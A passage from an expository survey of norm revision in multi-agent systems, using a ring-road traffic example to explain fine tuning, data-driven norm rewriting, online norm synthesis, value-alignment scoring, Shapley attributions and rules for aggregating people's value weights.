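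The standard for "good enough" was also modest in the city. The lowest threshold accepted configurations that met the objectives 37% of the time, and the best two met them 54% of the time. In all three studies, the program had perfect records of violations and the drivers' preferences never changed. Table size is another limit, because it grows exponentially with the number of norms. With ten norms, each in one of three states, an objective's table needs 59,049 rows for every context.

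Trying a bad norm in a simulator harms no one. On real roads, a council that needed four weeks to judge each new fine would spend almost a year on twelve revisions, and real crashes would happen in the meantime.

### Mistaking a correlation for an effect

The network learns which things happen together, but a norm may not be the reason they do. Suppose that few cars can speed on crowded evenings, when laps are slow whatever anyone does, and that many cars speed on quiet evenings, when laps are quick. Even if obeying the limit helps on both kinds of evening, speeding can appear to help when the data are combined.

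| Evenings | Success when cars speed | Success when cars obey |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 360 of 400 (90%) | 95 of 100 (95%) |
| Crowded | 20 of 50 (40%) | 225 of 450 (50%) |
| All | 380 of 450 (84%) | 320 of 550 (58%) |

A program given only the bottom row would relax the limit. Including traffic density as a context in the network, as the ring-road experiments did, avoids this error but doesn't help with unmeasured causes, such as worn tyres or a football match. Dell'Anna mentions a rule that would make the problem worse, a requirement always to drive faster than 70 km/h. In dense traffic, cars would break this rule because of the jam, rather than causing the jam by breaking it. Dell'Anna excludes such norms from the thesis's method for revising fines and, in later work on rewriting norms from records, also accepts that a program without information about the causes cannot guarantee a correct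 revision.

The program puts each revision into force and measures the result, so it can discover that a change has failed. The council could learn more reliably by raising the fine on randomly chosen evenings, as long as drivers know which fine applies. Crowded evenings and football matches would then be about equally common under either fine.

### Mistaking noise for a trend

Violations also rise and fall by chance. The 2018 program therefore waits for its probabilities to settle, but they settle only if agents behave consistently. If new drivers keep arriving, the program may wait forever or average together two quite different populations.

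Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, uses a standard statistical test called CUSUM (cumulative sum) to detect when behaviour changes. Suppose 5% of cars normally speed and the council allows for two points of random variation. Each day, the test adds any excess over 7% to a running total or subtracts any shortfall, with the total never falling below zero. It raises an alarm when the total passes ten points. A single day at 12% adds five points, which three normal days cancel. If the rate stays at 9%, the total grows by two points a day and triggers the alarm on the sixth day.

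A more sensitive alarm detects real changes sooner but gives more false alarms. Alqithami warns that false alarms can do nearly as much harm as inaction in safety-critical systems. They also become more frequent as the number of norms grows. If each of 100 norms has a 1% chance of a false alarm in any week, the council can expect one a week on average. In Alqithami's simulations with hostile agents, the median delay before detection was 71 time steps, and a quarter of detections took 177 or more. Agents who know the threshold can try to stay just below it, or work together to set off false alarms.

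The records may be wrong. If 2% of cars speed and a camera wrongly flags 5% of the others, the council sees a violation rate of about 7%, and most of those violations are false. The problem is greater where judging a violation takes interpretation. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) has a language model judge reports of misconduct and score each one 1 for a clear violation, 0 for none and 0.5 if it is uncertain. A network with only "obeyed" and "violated" cannot represent the middle score. Dell'Anna and colleagues suggest adding a layer to represent how reliable the monitoring is, but they did not test one.

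### Norms that work and still offend

Better statistics would not reveal that the parents object to a norm they obey. Ajmeri and colleagues address this problem by modelling how values and norms interact. They call a principal and its agent together an actor. Each actor looks for behaviour that satisfies both the organisation's norms and its own value preferences, and misalignment occurs when it cannot find any. They think that perfect agreement is unnecessary and that some disobedience may even be healthy.

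They list six kinds of mismatch, with examples mostly from a pandemic.

| Mismatch between | Their example | On the ring road |
|---|---|---|
| An actor's actions and its own values | A person gets vaccinated despite religious objections. | A resident who puts clean air first drives to work alone. |
| An actor's actions and a norm | A person wears no mask. | A taxi speeds. |
| An actor's values and a norm | Vaccination is compulsory. | A courier who puts punctuality first has to keep to 50 km/h. |
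| An actor's values and society's | A lung patient works with people who wear no masks. | A resident who puts clean air first lives among people who put punctuality first. |
| A norm and society's values | A vaccination rule outlasts the pandemic. | The limit still serves safety after most principals have come to put clean air first. |
| A norm and society's behaviour | Most passengers ignore a strict mask rule. | Most cars ignore the limit at night. |

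The council's cameras can detect only the second and last of these. For the others, Ajmeri and colleagues propose indicators such as formal objections, falling trust in the organisation, and how fair or burdensome people find a norm. They also suggest letting actors test a norm with small, low-risk violations, each with a justification. One violation may be noise, but repeated violations or objections would point to misalignment.

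They want to turn these indicators into indices for single actors, for groups and whole systems, and for changes over time. Combining individual scores into a group score is difficult, even with a simple scale from 0 for no misalignment to 1 for complete misalignment. If 90 actors score 0.1 and ten score 0.9, the average is 0.18, the same as if all 100 scored 0.18. A council that watched only the average would miss the ten people with a serious grievance.

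An index should also distinguish acceptance of a norm from fear of the fine. In the 2019 simulation, one type of driver prefers to drive fast but will pay nothing to do so, and another prefers to drive slowly. Both obey under any fine, so the cameras record no difference between them. The first type speeds only when there is no fine. The council might therefore learn more about acceptance from a week with broken cameras than from a year of good compliance figures, if drivers know that the cameras are off.

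Ajmeri and colleagues published this research programme in a conference track for speculative ideas. They report no experiments, give no formula for any index, and do not estimate how much misalignment is too much.

### When to act, and how often

Ajmeri and colleagues frame that last question around two tipping points. The first comes when a shift in values forces norms to change, for instance when people lose confidence that an organisation can protect their security and stop following its rules. The second comes when a norm produces a lasting change in values because people have come to accept it as their own. An organisation that knew how close it was to either point could decide when to revise a norm and when to resist pressure to change it.

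A norm can also change values for the worse. The Santa Fe Institute's *Designing a tipping point for climate action*, an account of a working group on climate policy, warns that badly designed policies may erode people's green values. A council that monitored only compliance could miss this damage until it needed those values, for example to win votes for a cleaner but slower road.

When to change a norm depends on how fast the environment changes, how fast the organisation revises norms and people absorb them, and how fast values change. Norms that lag behind the environment become irrelevant or lose people's trust. If norms or values change too quickly, people cannot coordinate because they don't know what to expect from each other.

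Quick revision can also make a norm swing back and forth. Suppose the council's program raises the fine when more than 20% of cars speed and lowers it when fewer than 15% do. When the fine is €100, 40% of cars speed, so the program raises it to €160. The taxis slow down and only 10% of cars speed, so the program lowers the fine to €100 again. The taxis speed up, and the cycle repeats. If the program lowered the fine only when fewer than 5% of cars were speeding, the fine would stay at €160.

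Delay can also make a program overcorrect. If drivers take a month to respond to a new fine and the program revises it every week, the program will raise the fine several times before the first increase has had its full effect. The fine will then be too high, and the program will cut it several times. Waiting at least a month between revisions would prevent this but would also leave a harmful norm in force longer.

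The programs that Dell'Anna and colleagues built avoid repeating the same changes endlessly by choosing fines they have not yet tried in the same context, and by stopping once the system meets its objectives often enough. This works as long as the drivers stay the same. If the taxi firm leaves the city, a fine that the programs have already rejected may become the right one, so they would have to give their old results less weight and try that fine again.

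## How can a program write a better norm from records of behaviour?

Changing a fine does not change the wording of the norm. If a speed limit starts in the wrong place or is set at the wrong speed, the council needs a different norm and may not know which one. In their 2022 work on data-driven revision, Dell'Anna and colleagues built a program that writes the new norm from records of what agents did. The program needs the current norm, the records, and a label on each record showing whether that behaviour helped or hurt the system's objectives. Unlike the programs that set fines, it does not need an estimate of what anyone would pay to break a norm.

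### A prohibition with a start and an end

The program revises conditional prohibitions with deadlines. Such a norm has three parts:

$$n = (\varphi_C,\ \varphi_P,\ \varphi_D)$$

The norm takes effect when the condition φ_C holds, prohibits φ_P, and ends at the deadline φ_D. For example, (*km 2 and car*, *over 70*, *km 7*) means that a car reaching the second kilometre of a motorway may not exceed 70 km/h until it reaches the seventh. Each part consists of simple facts joined by "and" and "or".

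A trace records one journey as a sequence of states *s*₁, …, *s*ₘ. It violates the norm if, for some *i* ≤ *j*, φ_C holds at *s*ᵢ, φ_P holds at *s*ⱼ, and φ_D holds nowhere from *s*ᵢ to *s*ⱼ. The program ignores any violations after the first.

A person or a separate program labels each trace good or bad. The revision program receives only the label, not the reason for it. This lets the council pursue objectives it could not write as norms. For example, it cannot usefully prohibit collisions, because a collision also depends on other drivers and the weather, but it can prohibit the speeds that tend to appear in bad traces.

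A norm classifies a trace correctly if the trace is good and obeys the norm, or is bad and violates it. The program looks for the norm with the highest accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{good traces that obey} + \text{bad traces that violate}}{\text{all traces}}$$

### Four journeys on the ring road

Suppose the council's 50 km/h limit starts at a bridge and ends at the next exit, and the tunnel before the bridge has no limit. The norm is (*bridge*, *over 50*, *exit*). The records list the top speed, in km/h, on each stretch of four journeys.

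| Journey | Tunnel | Bridge | Exit | Label | Under the old norm | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 48 | 45 | Good | Obeys | Yes |
| B | 45 | 58 | 45 | Good | Violates | No |
| C | 45 | 70 | 45 | Bad | Violates | Yes |
| D | 70 | 48 | 45 | Bad | Obeys | No |

The old norm has an accuracy of 50%. To improve it, the program first collects six groups of states. It can use the three groups from journeys that violate the norm to relax it, and the three from journeys that obey the norm to strengthen it.

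| States collected | In the example | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Violating journeys: where the norm came into force | Bridge, in B and C | Narrow the condition |
| Violating journeys: between that point and the violation | None | End the norm sooner |
| Violating journeys: where the violation happened | Bridge at 58 and at 70 | Narrow the prohibition |
| Obeying journeys: where a car did the prohibited thing while the norm was not in force | Tunnel at 70, in D | Widen the condition |
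| Obeying journeys: while the norm was in force | Bridge at 48, in A and D | Widen the prohibition |
| Obeying journeys: where the deadline ended the norm | Exit at 45, in A and D | End the norm later |

Next, the program builds new versions of each part from the facts in these states. It adds a fact with "and" to narrow a part, or with "or" to widen it. If the available speed facts are "over 40", "over 50" and "over 60", "over 50 and over 60" amounts to a limit of 60, while "over 50 or over 40" amounts to a limit of 40. The tunnel state in journey D gives the wider condition "bridge or tunnel". The program finds no useful change to the deadline in the records.

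Two conditions and three limits make six candidates, including the old norm. The program tests each one on the four journeys.

| Norm comes into force at | Limit of 40 | Limit of 50 | Limit of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 2 of 4 correct | 2 of 4 (old norm) | 3 of 4 |
| Bridge or tunnel | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The best candidate is a 60 km/h limit from the tunnel to the exit. It is an alteration because it no longer forbids journey B and now forbids journey D. If the council had allowed the program only to relax the norm, or only to strengthen it, the best result would have been three out of four.

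However, any limit from 58 to 69 would classify all four journeys correctly. The program chose 60 only because its vocabulary contained no other speed in that range.

### How well the revised norms did

Dell'Anna and colleagues tested the method on a 10-kilometre motorway in the traffic simulator SUMO. About half of the vehicles were cars and half were trucks. Three quarters of all vehicles always obeyed the norms, and the rest ignored them. A journey counted as good if it took less than 450 seconds and the vehicle's carbon dioxide emissions never reached 100 grams per second. The revision program did not have this definition.

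The researchers ran 100 simulations, each with a different speed norm chosen at random, and recorded 1,500 journeys in each. The program then relaxed, strengthened and altered every norm. As a baseline, they picked one of the program's candidates at random instead of the most accurate one.

| Type of revision | Original norms | Random candidate | Most accurate candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxation | 54% | 52% | 56% |
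| Strengthening | 54% | 51% | 75% |
| Alteration | 54% | 51% | 78% |

The baseline shows that generating candidates achieves nothing without the test that follows. The original norms were also easy to beat. About 53% of the journeys were good, so a norm that forbade nothing would have scored almost as well. At least half of the norms gained nothing from strengthening, and at least a quarter gained nothing from alteration, while one norm gained 88 percentage points.

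High accuracy does not always mean a useful norm. In one simulation, 89% of the journeys were bad even though they obeyed the norm. A norm that no driver could obey would have scored at least 89% there, because every bad journey would break it. Dell'Anna and colleagues explain that such data can arise when a very low speed limit slows everyone down and causes a jam, so that every journey is both obedient and bad. The program can then only propose a stricter norm, although the road may need a higher limit. They recommend collecting records under several norms, and possibly under none.

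The gains shrank on new data. When the researchers held back a quarter of the journeys from each simulation, the altered norms scored 78% on those as well. But these journeys took place under the same norm as the ones the program had learned from. On separate journeys with no norm in force, the altered norms averaged 59% and the originals 50%, and the median rose only from 61% to 62%. (The conclusion of the work gives average improvements of about 30% and 13%, which do not match the 24 and 9 points in its tables.)

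In another experiment the program revised a speed norm and a safety-distance norm together. It chose either the best version of each separately or the best-scoring pair. The pair score counts a bad journey in full only if it violates both norms, although in practice a driver is in breach after violating either one. A more natural measure counts a bad journey as correctly forbidden if it violates at least one norm, and a good journey as correctly allowed if it violates neither. On that measure, the published averages give 51% for the original pairs, 80% for norms chosen separately and 74% for norms chosen as a pair, so the simpler method of choosing each norm separately did better.

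All these figures measure how well a norm sorts past journeys. The researchers did not put the revised norms into force and count how many journeys then met the objectives.

### Why the program settles for a good norm

A norm that classifies every trace correctly would be better, but sometimes none exists. Suppose a good journey passes through the tunnel, the bridge and the exit, and a bad one is identical except that the car spends two time steps in the tunnel instead of one. No conditional prohibition can separate them, because such a norm cannot depend on how many time steps in a row the car spends in the same place.

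Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022) proved in *The Complexity of Norm Synthesis and Revision* that even finding out whether a perfect norm exists is NP-complete. A program can check a proposed norm quickly, but a fast method that always found a perfect norm when one exists could also be used to quickly solve every other problem in NP, a large class that includes many difficult scheduling and logic problems.

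Their proof turns one of those problems, 3SAT, into a set of traces. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of variables can each be made true or false so that every clause holds, where a clause is something like "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true". Each variable becomes a pair of states, *u* and *v*. Any perfect norm for these traces must come into force at a state *s*, prohibit a state *t*, and have exactly one state of each pair as a deadline. The variable is true if that deadline is *u* and false if it is *v*. Each clause becomes a good trace that runs from *s* to *t* through three of these states. The trace obeys the norm only if at least one of the three is a deadline, so at least one part of the clause must be true. Any perfect norm therefore gives a solution to the 3SAT problem.

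The same result holds for obligations, for sets of norms, and for finding a perfect norm within a given number of edits of the old one. So if a council wants to change a familiar rule as little as possible, the search is not easier in general.

The number of possible norms gives an idea of the difficulty. Three yes-or-no facts can describe eight states, and each of a norm's three parts can pick out any of 256 sets of those states, which makes nearly 17 million combinations. With five facts, there are about 8 × 10²⁸.

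Dell'Anna and colleagues also showed that if any set of norms can classify the traces perfectly, then a set with at most one norm per bad trace can too. A set of that size is manageable for a computer but not for a driver, because a city with 700 bad journeys on record might end up with 700 norms, each fitted to a single incident.

The data-driven program avoids the full search by restricting what it considers. In the motorway experiments, it used only the eight speeds, distances or positions nearest to the current ones, which restricted it to 1,024 combinations of facts for each part. With restrictions of this kind, its running time grows only polynomially with the amount of data, but it may miss a good norm. For example, if the current speed limit is 10 km/h, the eight nearest speeds in the data might go no higher than 24, even though 35 would be the right limit. Revising the same norm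 several times could help in principle, but brought no further gain in the experiments.

Revising many norms together is a bigger problem for a large system. Alteration produced an average of 218 candidates per norm, so the candidates for two norms can be combined in about 47,500 ways, and those for ten norms in about 2 × 10²³. The program can test a random sample of the combinations, but with ten norms even a billion samples would cover almost none of them. A city with hundreds of interacting norms would have to revise them in small groups and accept that some good combinations will never be tested.

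### Building norms from collisions

A program can also start without any norms and write one each time something goes wrong. *On-line norm synthesis for open Multi-Agent Systems* (Morales, 2015) describes a family of programs that do this while the system runs. The first, BASE, looks for norms that prevent conflicts. IRON and SIMON also try to keep the set of norms compact, LION tries to leave agents as much freedom as possible, and DESMON lets the designer choose how much evidence a norm needs.

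In a simple example, two cars reach a junction at the same time, one to the right of the other. Both drive on and collide. The program picks one car as responsible and examines the moment before the crash, when that car drove on with nothing on its left or in front of it and a car approaching from its right. The program then writes a norm that prohibits driving on in that situation, which amounts to the familiar rule of giving way to the right.

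The program may have attributed a conflict to the wrong car or action, so it keeps testing the norm on two measures. Effectiveness is the share of obeyed cases with no conflict afterwards. Necessity is the share of violations followed by a conflict. If cars obey the give-way norm 100 times and collide in five of those cases, its effectiveness is 0.95. If they break it 40 times and collide in two of those cases, its necessity is only 0.05, which suggests that the norm restricts drivers for little benefit.

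In Morales's traffic experiments, IRON gave each new norm a score of 0.5 on both measures, then tracked a range for each based on the last 100 values. It dropped a norm only if the upper end of either range fell below 0.2, so a single bad result was not enough. If several norms differed in one detail and all performed well, IRON merged them into a general one. For instance, it could replace separate norms for a car, a wall or an empty space ahead with one that applies whatever is ahead. It kept the specific norms so it could restore them if the general one proved too broad.

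The necessity test relies on cases where cars break the norm. If every car obeys, the program has no evidence of what would happen without the norm, and an outdated norm can stay in force indefinitely. Morales's simulations include a fixed rate of violations, 30% of decisions in one example. On a real road, cars would rarely break a very well enforced norm, so the program would have little evidence for the test.

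These programs need a way to recognise a conflict, identify an agent responsible for it, and work out what that agent perceived and did. They also need a grammar that defines which norms are possible. They do not need labelled records or knowledge of how the agents work inside. Morales assumes that a visible action by one of the agents involved, one step before the conflict, causes it. This assumption suits two cars at a junction, but would not suit a jam that began with a lane change ten minutes earlier, or air pollution to which thousands of cars contribute.

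The grammar largely determines how much computation IRON needs. In the traffic experiments, a norm described three cells in front of a car, each in one of seven ways, so there were 7³ = 343 possible norms. IRON's worst-case running time grows with the number of possible norms multiplied by the number of agents and the number of norms it has stored. That is manageable with 343 possible norms, but if cars could see ten cells, there would be 282 million. IRON does not normally have to examine them all, because it creates norms only in response to conflicts that have occurred or by generalising those norms.

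This also means that someone has to crash before the program can write a better norm. Crashes in a simulator hurt no one, but a city would want to use near misses instead.

### Proving that a norm will work

If the designer has a complete model of the system, a program can search for a norm guaranteed to meet the objective. The norm may have to depend on what happened earlier. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, illustrate this with a producer that can serve one customer at a time and two customers who both keep asking. A norm without memory can forbid serving the first customer, forbid serving the second, or forbid neither. The first two options shut one customer out for good, and the third allows the producer to ignore one forever. A norm that tracks whose turn it is solves the problem.

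Such a norm could help at the ring road's crowded entrances. Closing the same half of the ramps every evening shuts out the same people, but a norm that depends on earlier closures could require the ramps to open in turn.

Huang and colleagues call this a dynamic normative system and define it as (*Q*, δₙ, δᵤ, *q*₀). *Q* is the set of states the norm can be in, such as "first customer's turn" and "second customer's turn", and *q*₀ is its starting state. The function δₙ gives the actions forbidden in each situation, and δᵤ updates the norm's state as the situation changes. The designer writes the objective as a formula, for instance that every request is eventually met whatever happens. The program then determines whether any norm of this form guarantees the objective.

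In *Automatic Synthesis of Dynamic Norms for Multi-Agent Systems*, Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues extended the approach to objectives about what particular agents can do. In their example, one agent can only wait, while a second can wait or ask the first for work. The objective is that the first agent can get two rests in a row after each piece of work. Without a norm, the second agent can keep asking. A norm with a counter prevents this by making the second agent wait two steps after each request before asking again.

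To find such norms, the method adds an imaginary player whose only moves are to declare other agents' actions illegal. If this player has a strategy that achieves the objective however the unconstrained agents behave, the program can convert that strategy directly into a norm. The program needs information about the agents' possible actions but not their preferences.

The guarantee covers only what the formula contains. If the new objective is a quieter street, the program may ban everyone from driving above 20 mph, which would also slow ambulances. Alechina and colleagues recommend joining the old objectives to the new one with "and" before looking for a norm. The program can then ban fast driving only for the people who cause the problem, or report that no norm meets all the objectives.

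The proof can take a very long time to compute. Huang and colleagues showed that finding a norm in their setting is EXPTIME-complete, so for any algorithm the time grows exponentially in the worst case with the size of the model and the objective. The model is already large, because its size is the number of states. Twenty cars that can each be in ten places have 10²⁰ possible arrangements. For the objectives that Alechina and colleagues study, the known upper limits on the time are higher still. If the objective is that some agents must be able to do something, the limit is doubly exponential, growing like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is about 4 billion when *n* is 5 and 18 billion billion when *n* is 6. If the objective is that some agents must be unable to do something, the limit is generally triply exponential.

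In the worst case, choosing which old norms to remove to meet a new objective means checking every subset of them, and 20 norms have over a million subsets. Small or well-structured systems may be much easier, so the method suits a warehouse with a few robots better than a city.

| | Revision from records | Online synthesis | Synthesis from a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed in advance | A current norm, a list of usable facts, labelled traces | A way to detect and explain conflicts, a grammar of norms | All states, actions and their effects, and the objective as a formula |
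| Result | A norm that fits the records better | Norms that keep passing tests in use | A norm that provably meets the objective in the model |
| Cost | Polynomial, if the designer limits the candidates | Depends mainly on how many norms the grammar allows | Exponential or worse |

### Where the objective stops protecting the system

All three methods test a norm against the objective before adopting it or while it is in use. On the four journeys above, the data-driven program would reject a 90 km/h limit because it permits both bad journeys. IRON would keep a norm only while the norm continued to prevent conflicts. A model-based program would return only norms it had proved to meet the objective.

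This protection depends on how well the labels, the definition of a conflict or the formula capture the road's purpose, and all of them capture it imperfectly. If the labels cover only lap times and hard braking, closing half of the ramps can appear to work very well, because the records contain no traces from the people shut out. IRON has a similar gap if it counts only collisions as conflicts, because it then ignores how long cars have to wait.

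Accuracy is also a poor measure when disasters are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 journeys end in a crash. A norm that forbids nothing classifies 99% of them correctly. A norm that would have forbidden all ten crashes, along with 50 harmless journeys, scores 95%, so a program that maximises accuracy would choose to forbid nothing. Dell'Anna and colleagues avoided this problem by using data that were split roughly evenly between good and bad journeys overall. They note that a designer can replace accuracy with a measure that weights the two kinds of error differently. If missing a crash counted as much as forbidding 100 harmless journeys, the second norm would score much better. Someone has to choose that weight, because it can't be worked out from the records.

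Drivers will also respond to the new norm. Journey B reached 58 km/h under a limit of 50 and did no harm. If its driver habitually goes 8 km/h over the limit, they will drive at 68 under a limit of 60. None of the four records shows whether 68 is safe, and a car caused trouble at 70. To account for this, the council can put the new norm into force for a trial period, label the new journeys and run the program again. Dell'Anna and colleagues propose repeating this process but leave it to future work.

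A model-based proof covers every choice the agents could make, so it doesn't depend on how they usually behave. But both model-based methods assume that agents can't break the norm. Alechina and colleagues expect that their method could easily produce norms backed by sanctions, and Huang and colleagues leave that extension to future work. If the council enforces a proven norm with a €100 fine, the proof no longer holds for a taxi whose principal is willing to pay.

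## How can norms be chosen to fit values, and revised when values shift?

None of the methods for writing norms would help the parents on the ring road whose children have asthma, because neither of the road's objectives covers clean air. Before a program can take clean air into account, somebody has to express that value as a number.

### Turning a value into a score

Suppose the council scores the air beside the road at the end of each evening, from −1 for very dirty to 1 for very clean. It simulates ten evenings with a 50 km/h limit. Eight end with a score of 0.6 and two with 0.1, so the average is 0.5. This average is the norm's alignment with clean air. If a 40 km/h limit averages 0.7, its relative alignment, the difference between the two averages, is 0.2.

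Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, start from the preferences of a single agent. Let *Prf*(*s*, *s*′) be a number from −1 to 1 for how much the agent prefers state *s*′ to state *s* with respect to a value *v*. The alignment of a norm *n* is the average preference per step over all the paths that are possible under the norm:

$$Algn_{n,v} = \frac{\sum_{p}\sum_{d} Prf_{v}(s_{d-1}, s_{d})}{\sum_{p} length(p)}$$

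Here *p* is a path, and the two states are those before and after step *d*. If there are too many paths to count, the program samples some at random. The definition treats every step as equally likely, which Sierra and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

Sierra and colleagues tried the approach on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both gain 6 if they cooperate and 3 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gains 9 and the other gains nothing. The norms were no tax, a flat tax of one third, and a progressive tax that takes nothing from a gain of 3, 3 from a gain of 6, and 5 from a gain of 9. They wrote four formulas for what "equality" might mean to a player. The first depends only on the gap between the players' gains, and the last depends only on the player's own gain.

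When one player always made the same choice and the other chose at random, the progressive tax was best aligned with the first formula. With the last formula, having no tax was always at least as good as having either tax. The flat tax cuts the gap in euros by a third, but it never did better than having no tax on the first formula, because that formula divides the gap by the richer player's total, which also falls by a third.

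Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, score only the final state of each path. Let *f* be a function that scores states from −1 to 1, and let *out*(*P*) be the final state of a random path under the norms *N*:

$$Algn_{N,v} = E\left[f_v(out(P))\right]$$

A tax that ruins people for nine years and restores their wealth in the tenth can therefore score as well as one that never harmed them. Montes and Sierra note that a designer could instead use the average or lowest score along the path. In an earlier version, *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* (2021), they explain that they score the whole society from the viewpoint of an outside assessor, such as a tax authority, so individual agents' interpretations of a value don't count.

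### A society that pays tax

Their example has 200 agents, each with a random initial wealth between 0 and 100. In every round, the program ranks them by wealth and divides them into five groups of 40. One norm sets each group's tax rate, as a share of its members' wealth. The tax goes into a common fund, which grows by 5%, and a second norm sets how much of the fund each group gets back. Ten agents always try to evade the tax. A third norm sets the chance of catching them, up to 50%, and a fourth sets the fine they pay on top of the tax.

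The two values are equality and fairness. The equality score is 1 − 2*G*, where *G* is the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same wealth. The fairness score is 2*q* − 1, where *q* is the share of evaders who end up in the poorest group.

A genetic algorithm searches for good settings. It starts with 100 random tax systems, picks pairs of high-scoring ones, blends their settings to make new systems and repeats, keeping the best five each time. To score one system, the program simulates 500 societies for ten rounds each. A full search of 500 generations would therefore take about 250 million simulated rounds, even though the model has only twelve settings.

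Montes and Sierra ran the search for each value separately and for two combinations of the values' scores: their product, adjusted so that two negative scores do not give a positive result, and the lower of the two average scores. The table lists tax rates and fund shares from the poorest group to the richest.

| Norms tuned for | Tax rates (%) | Shares of fund (%) | Chance of being caught | Fine | Equality score | Fairness score |
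|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no taxes or fines) | 0 for all | 20 each | 0% | 0% | 0.34 | −0.59 |
| Equality | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 44% | 61% | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 45% | 56% | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Product of both | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 | 31% | 77% | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Lower of the two | 4, 60, 74, 33, 58 | 3, 37, 35, 16, 9 | 45% | 85% | 0.74 | 0.74 |

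The norms tuned for equality nearly eliminate differences in wealth but leave many evaders among the richest agents. Montes and Sierra conclude that these norms neglect fairness, while the norms tuned for fairness also promote equality. The equality norms do not neglect fairness entirely, though, since they raise the fairness score from −0.59 to −0.28.

### Which norm deserves the credit?

To find out how much each norm contributes, Montes and Sierra use the Shapley value, a way of dividing a group's winnings among its members that comes from game theory. ("Value" here means a payoff, not a standard such as safety.) The program introduces the norms one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each norm adds to the score when it arrives:

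$$\varphi_i = \frac{1}{|N|!}\sum_{\pi}\left[Algn(B_{\pi,i} \cup \{n_i\}) - Algn(B_{\pi,i})\right]$$

Here π is an order, and *B* is the set of norms that come before norm *i* in that order.

Suppose the ring road could have two norms, one requiring cameras and one setting a fine for speeding. The safety score is 0.1 with neither. Cameras alone raise it to 0.2, because some drivers slow down when they see one. A fine alone leaves it at 0.1, because nobody catches the speeders. With both, the score is 0.7.

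| Order | Added by the cameras | Added by the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras first | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Fine first | 0.6 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The two shares sum to 0.6, which is the whole improvement from 0.1 to 0.7.

In the tax model, the tax rates account for 0.50 of the 0.61 improvement in equality, redistribution for 0.03, detection for 0.07 and fines for 0.01. For fairness, the tax rates contribute only 0.19, while the other three norms contribute between 0.42 and 0.46 each. These norms depend on one another, because uncaught evaders get rich and fines are useless without detection.

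When Montes and Sierra tuned the norms for the product of both scores, the tax rates had a Shapley value of zero. The tax rates could still matter, because a norm that helps in some combinations and does equal harm in others also gets a value of zero. A zero value shows that a norm has no effect only if adding a norm never lowers the score, and of the three systems they tested, only the one tuned for equality met that condition. Calculating Shapley values also takes a lot of computing as norms are added, because each one doubles the number of combinations to simulate.

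### When the weights shift

Suppose the society's score is a weighted average of equality and fairness, and its members come to care more about equality. We can work out which of the four tax systems is best for each weight from the published scores alone.

| Weight on equality | Tuned for equality | Tuned for fairness | Tuned for the product | Tuned for the lower score | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
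| 20% | −0.03 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.74 | Fairness |
| 50% | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.74 | Product |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.74 | Product |
| 90% | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.74 | Equality |

When the weight rises from 20% to 50%, the tax on the second-poorest group changes most, from 30% to 79%. Between 50% and 70%, no norm changes. By 90%, the poorest group's tax and its share of the fund have each risen from 2% to 20%. A large shift in values may therefore require no revision. A small shift near a boundary can require replacing the whole system, as happens between weights of 82% and 84%, where the best choice switches from the system tuned for the product to the one tuned for equality, for a gain of less than 0.02. To avoid switching back and forth, a council could require a minimum gain before it revises anything.

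A new search over all possible tax systems would probably find compromises between these four, making the jumps smaller, but it might also change norms for no good reason. The published search stops as soon as a system scores above 0.9, so each system tuned for a single value is just the first good one the program reached, and another run could stop at quite different settings. The Shapley values show that fines contribute almost nothing to equality, so a society that moves towards equality has little reason to cut its fine from 77% to 61%, even though the table suggests it. To discourage needless changes, a designer could start the new search from the norms in force and subtract a penalty from the score for each change.

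Riad, Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023) use an evolutionary search that optimises several values at once, including those of different groups of agents. Such a search can produce a set of norms, none of which can be improved on one value without doing worse on another. If the weights on the values shift later, the council can choose again from this set, as long as traffic and drivers' behaviour have not changed. The council still needs to know that the weights have shifted, and the misalignment indices proposed by Ajmeri and colleagues are meant to reveal this.

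### Whose weights?

The principals on the ring road disagree about the weights, so the council also needs a rule for combining them. Sierra and colleagues point out that the result can depend on whether the council combines across people or across values first. Suppose one driver scores a norm 1 for safety and 0 for clean air, and another scores it the other way round. If the council first averages the drivers' scores for each value and then takes the lower average, the norm gets 0.5. If it first takes each driver's lower score and then averages those, the norm gets 0. If both steps use simple averages, the order makes no difference.

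Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, put several rules into one formula. If person *i* gives a value the weight *xᵢ* and has influence *wᵢ*, the consensus is the number *x* that minimises

$$U_p = \left(\sum_i w_i\,|x_i - x|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

The designer chooses *p*. Setting it to 1 minimises total disagreement, which Lera-Leri and colleagues call the utilitarian solution. Setting it to infinity minimises the disagreement of the person furthest from the consensus, which they call the egalitarian solution. Suppose ten principals with equal influence each score clean air out of ten.

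| Rule | Seven give 1 point, three give 9 | Nine give 1 point, one gives 9 |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 1 (the median) | 1 | 1 |
| *p* = 2 (the average) | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| *p* = ∞ (halfway between the extremes) | 5 | 5 |

Under the first rule, the minority has no effect on the result, even when it is three people in ten. The last rule gives a lone dissenter as much influence as the other nine residents together, whatever their influence weights. It also rewards exaggeration, since a resident who wants 5 points can claim 9 and move the consensus from 3 to 5. With the average, a larger minority moves the result further, but the result may be a number that nobody wants.

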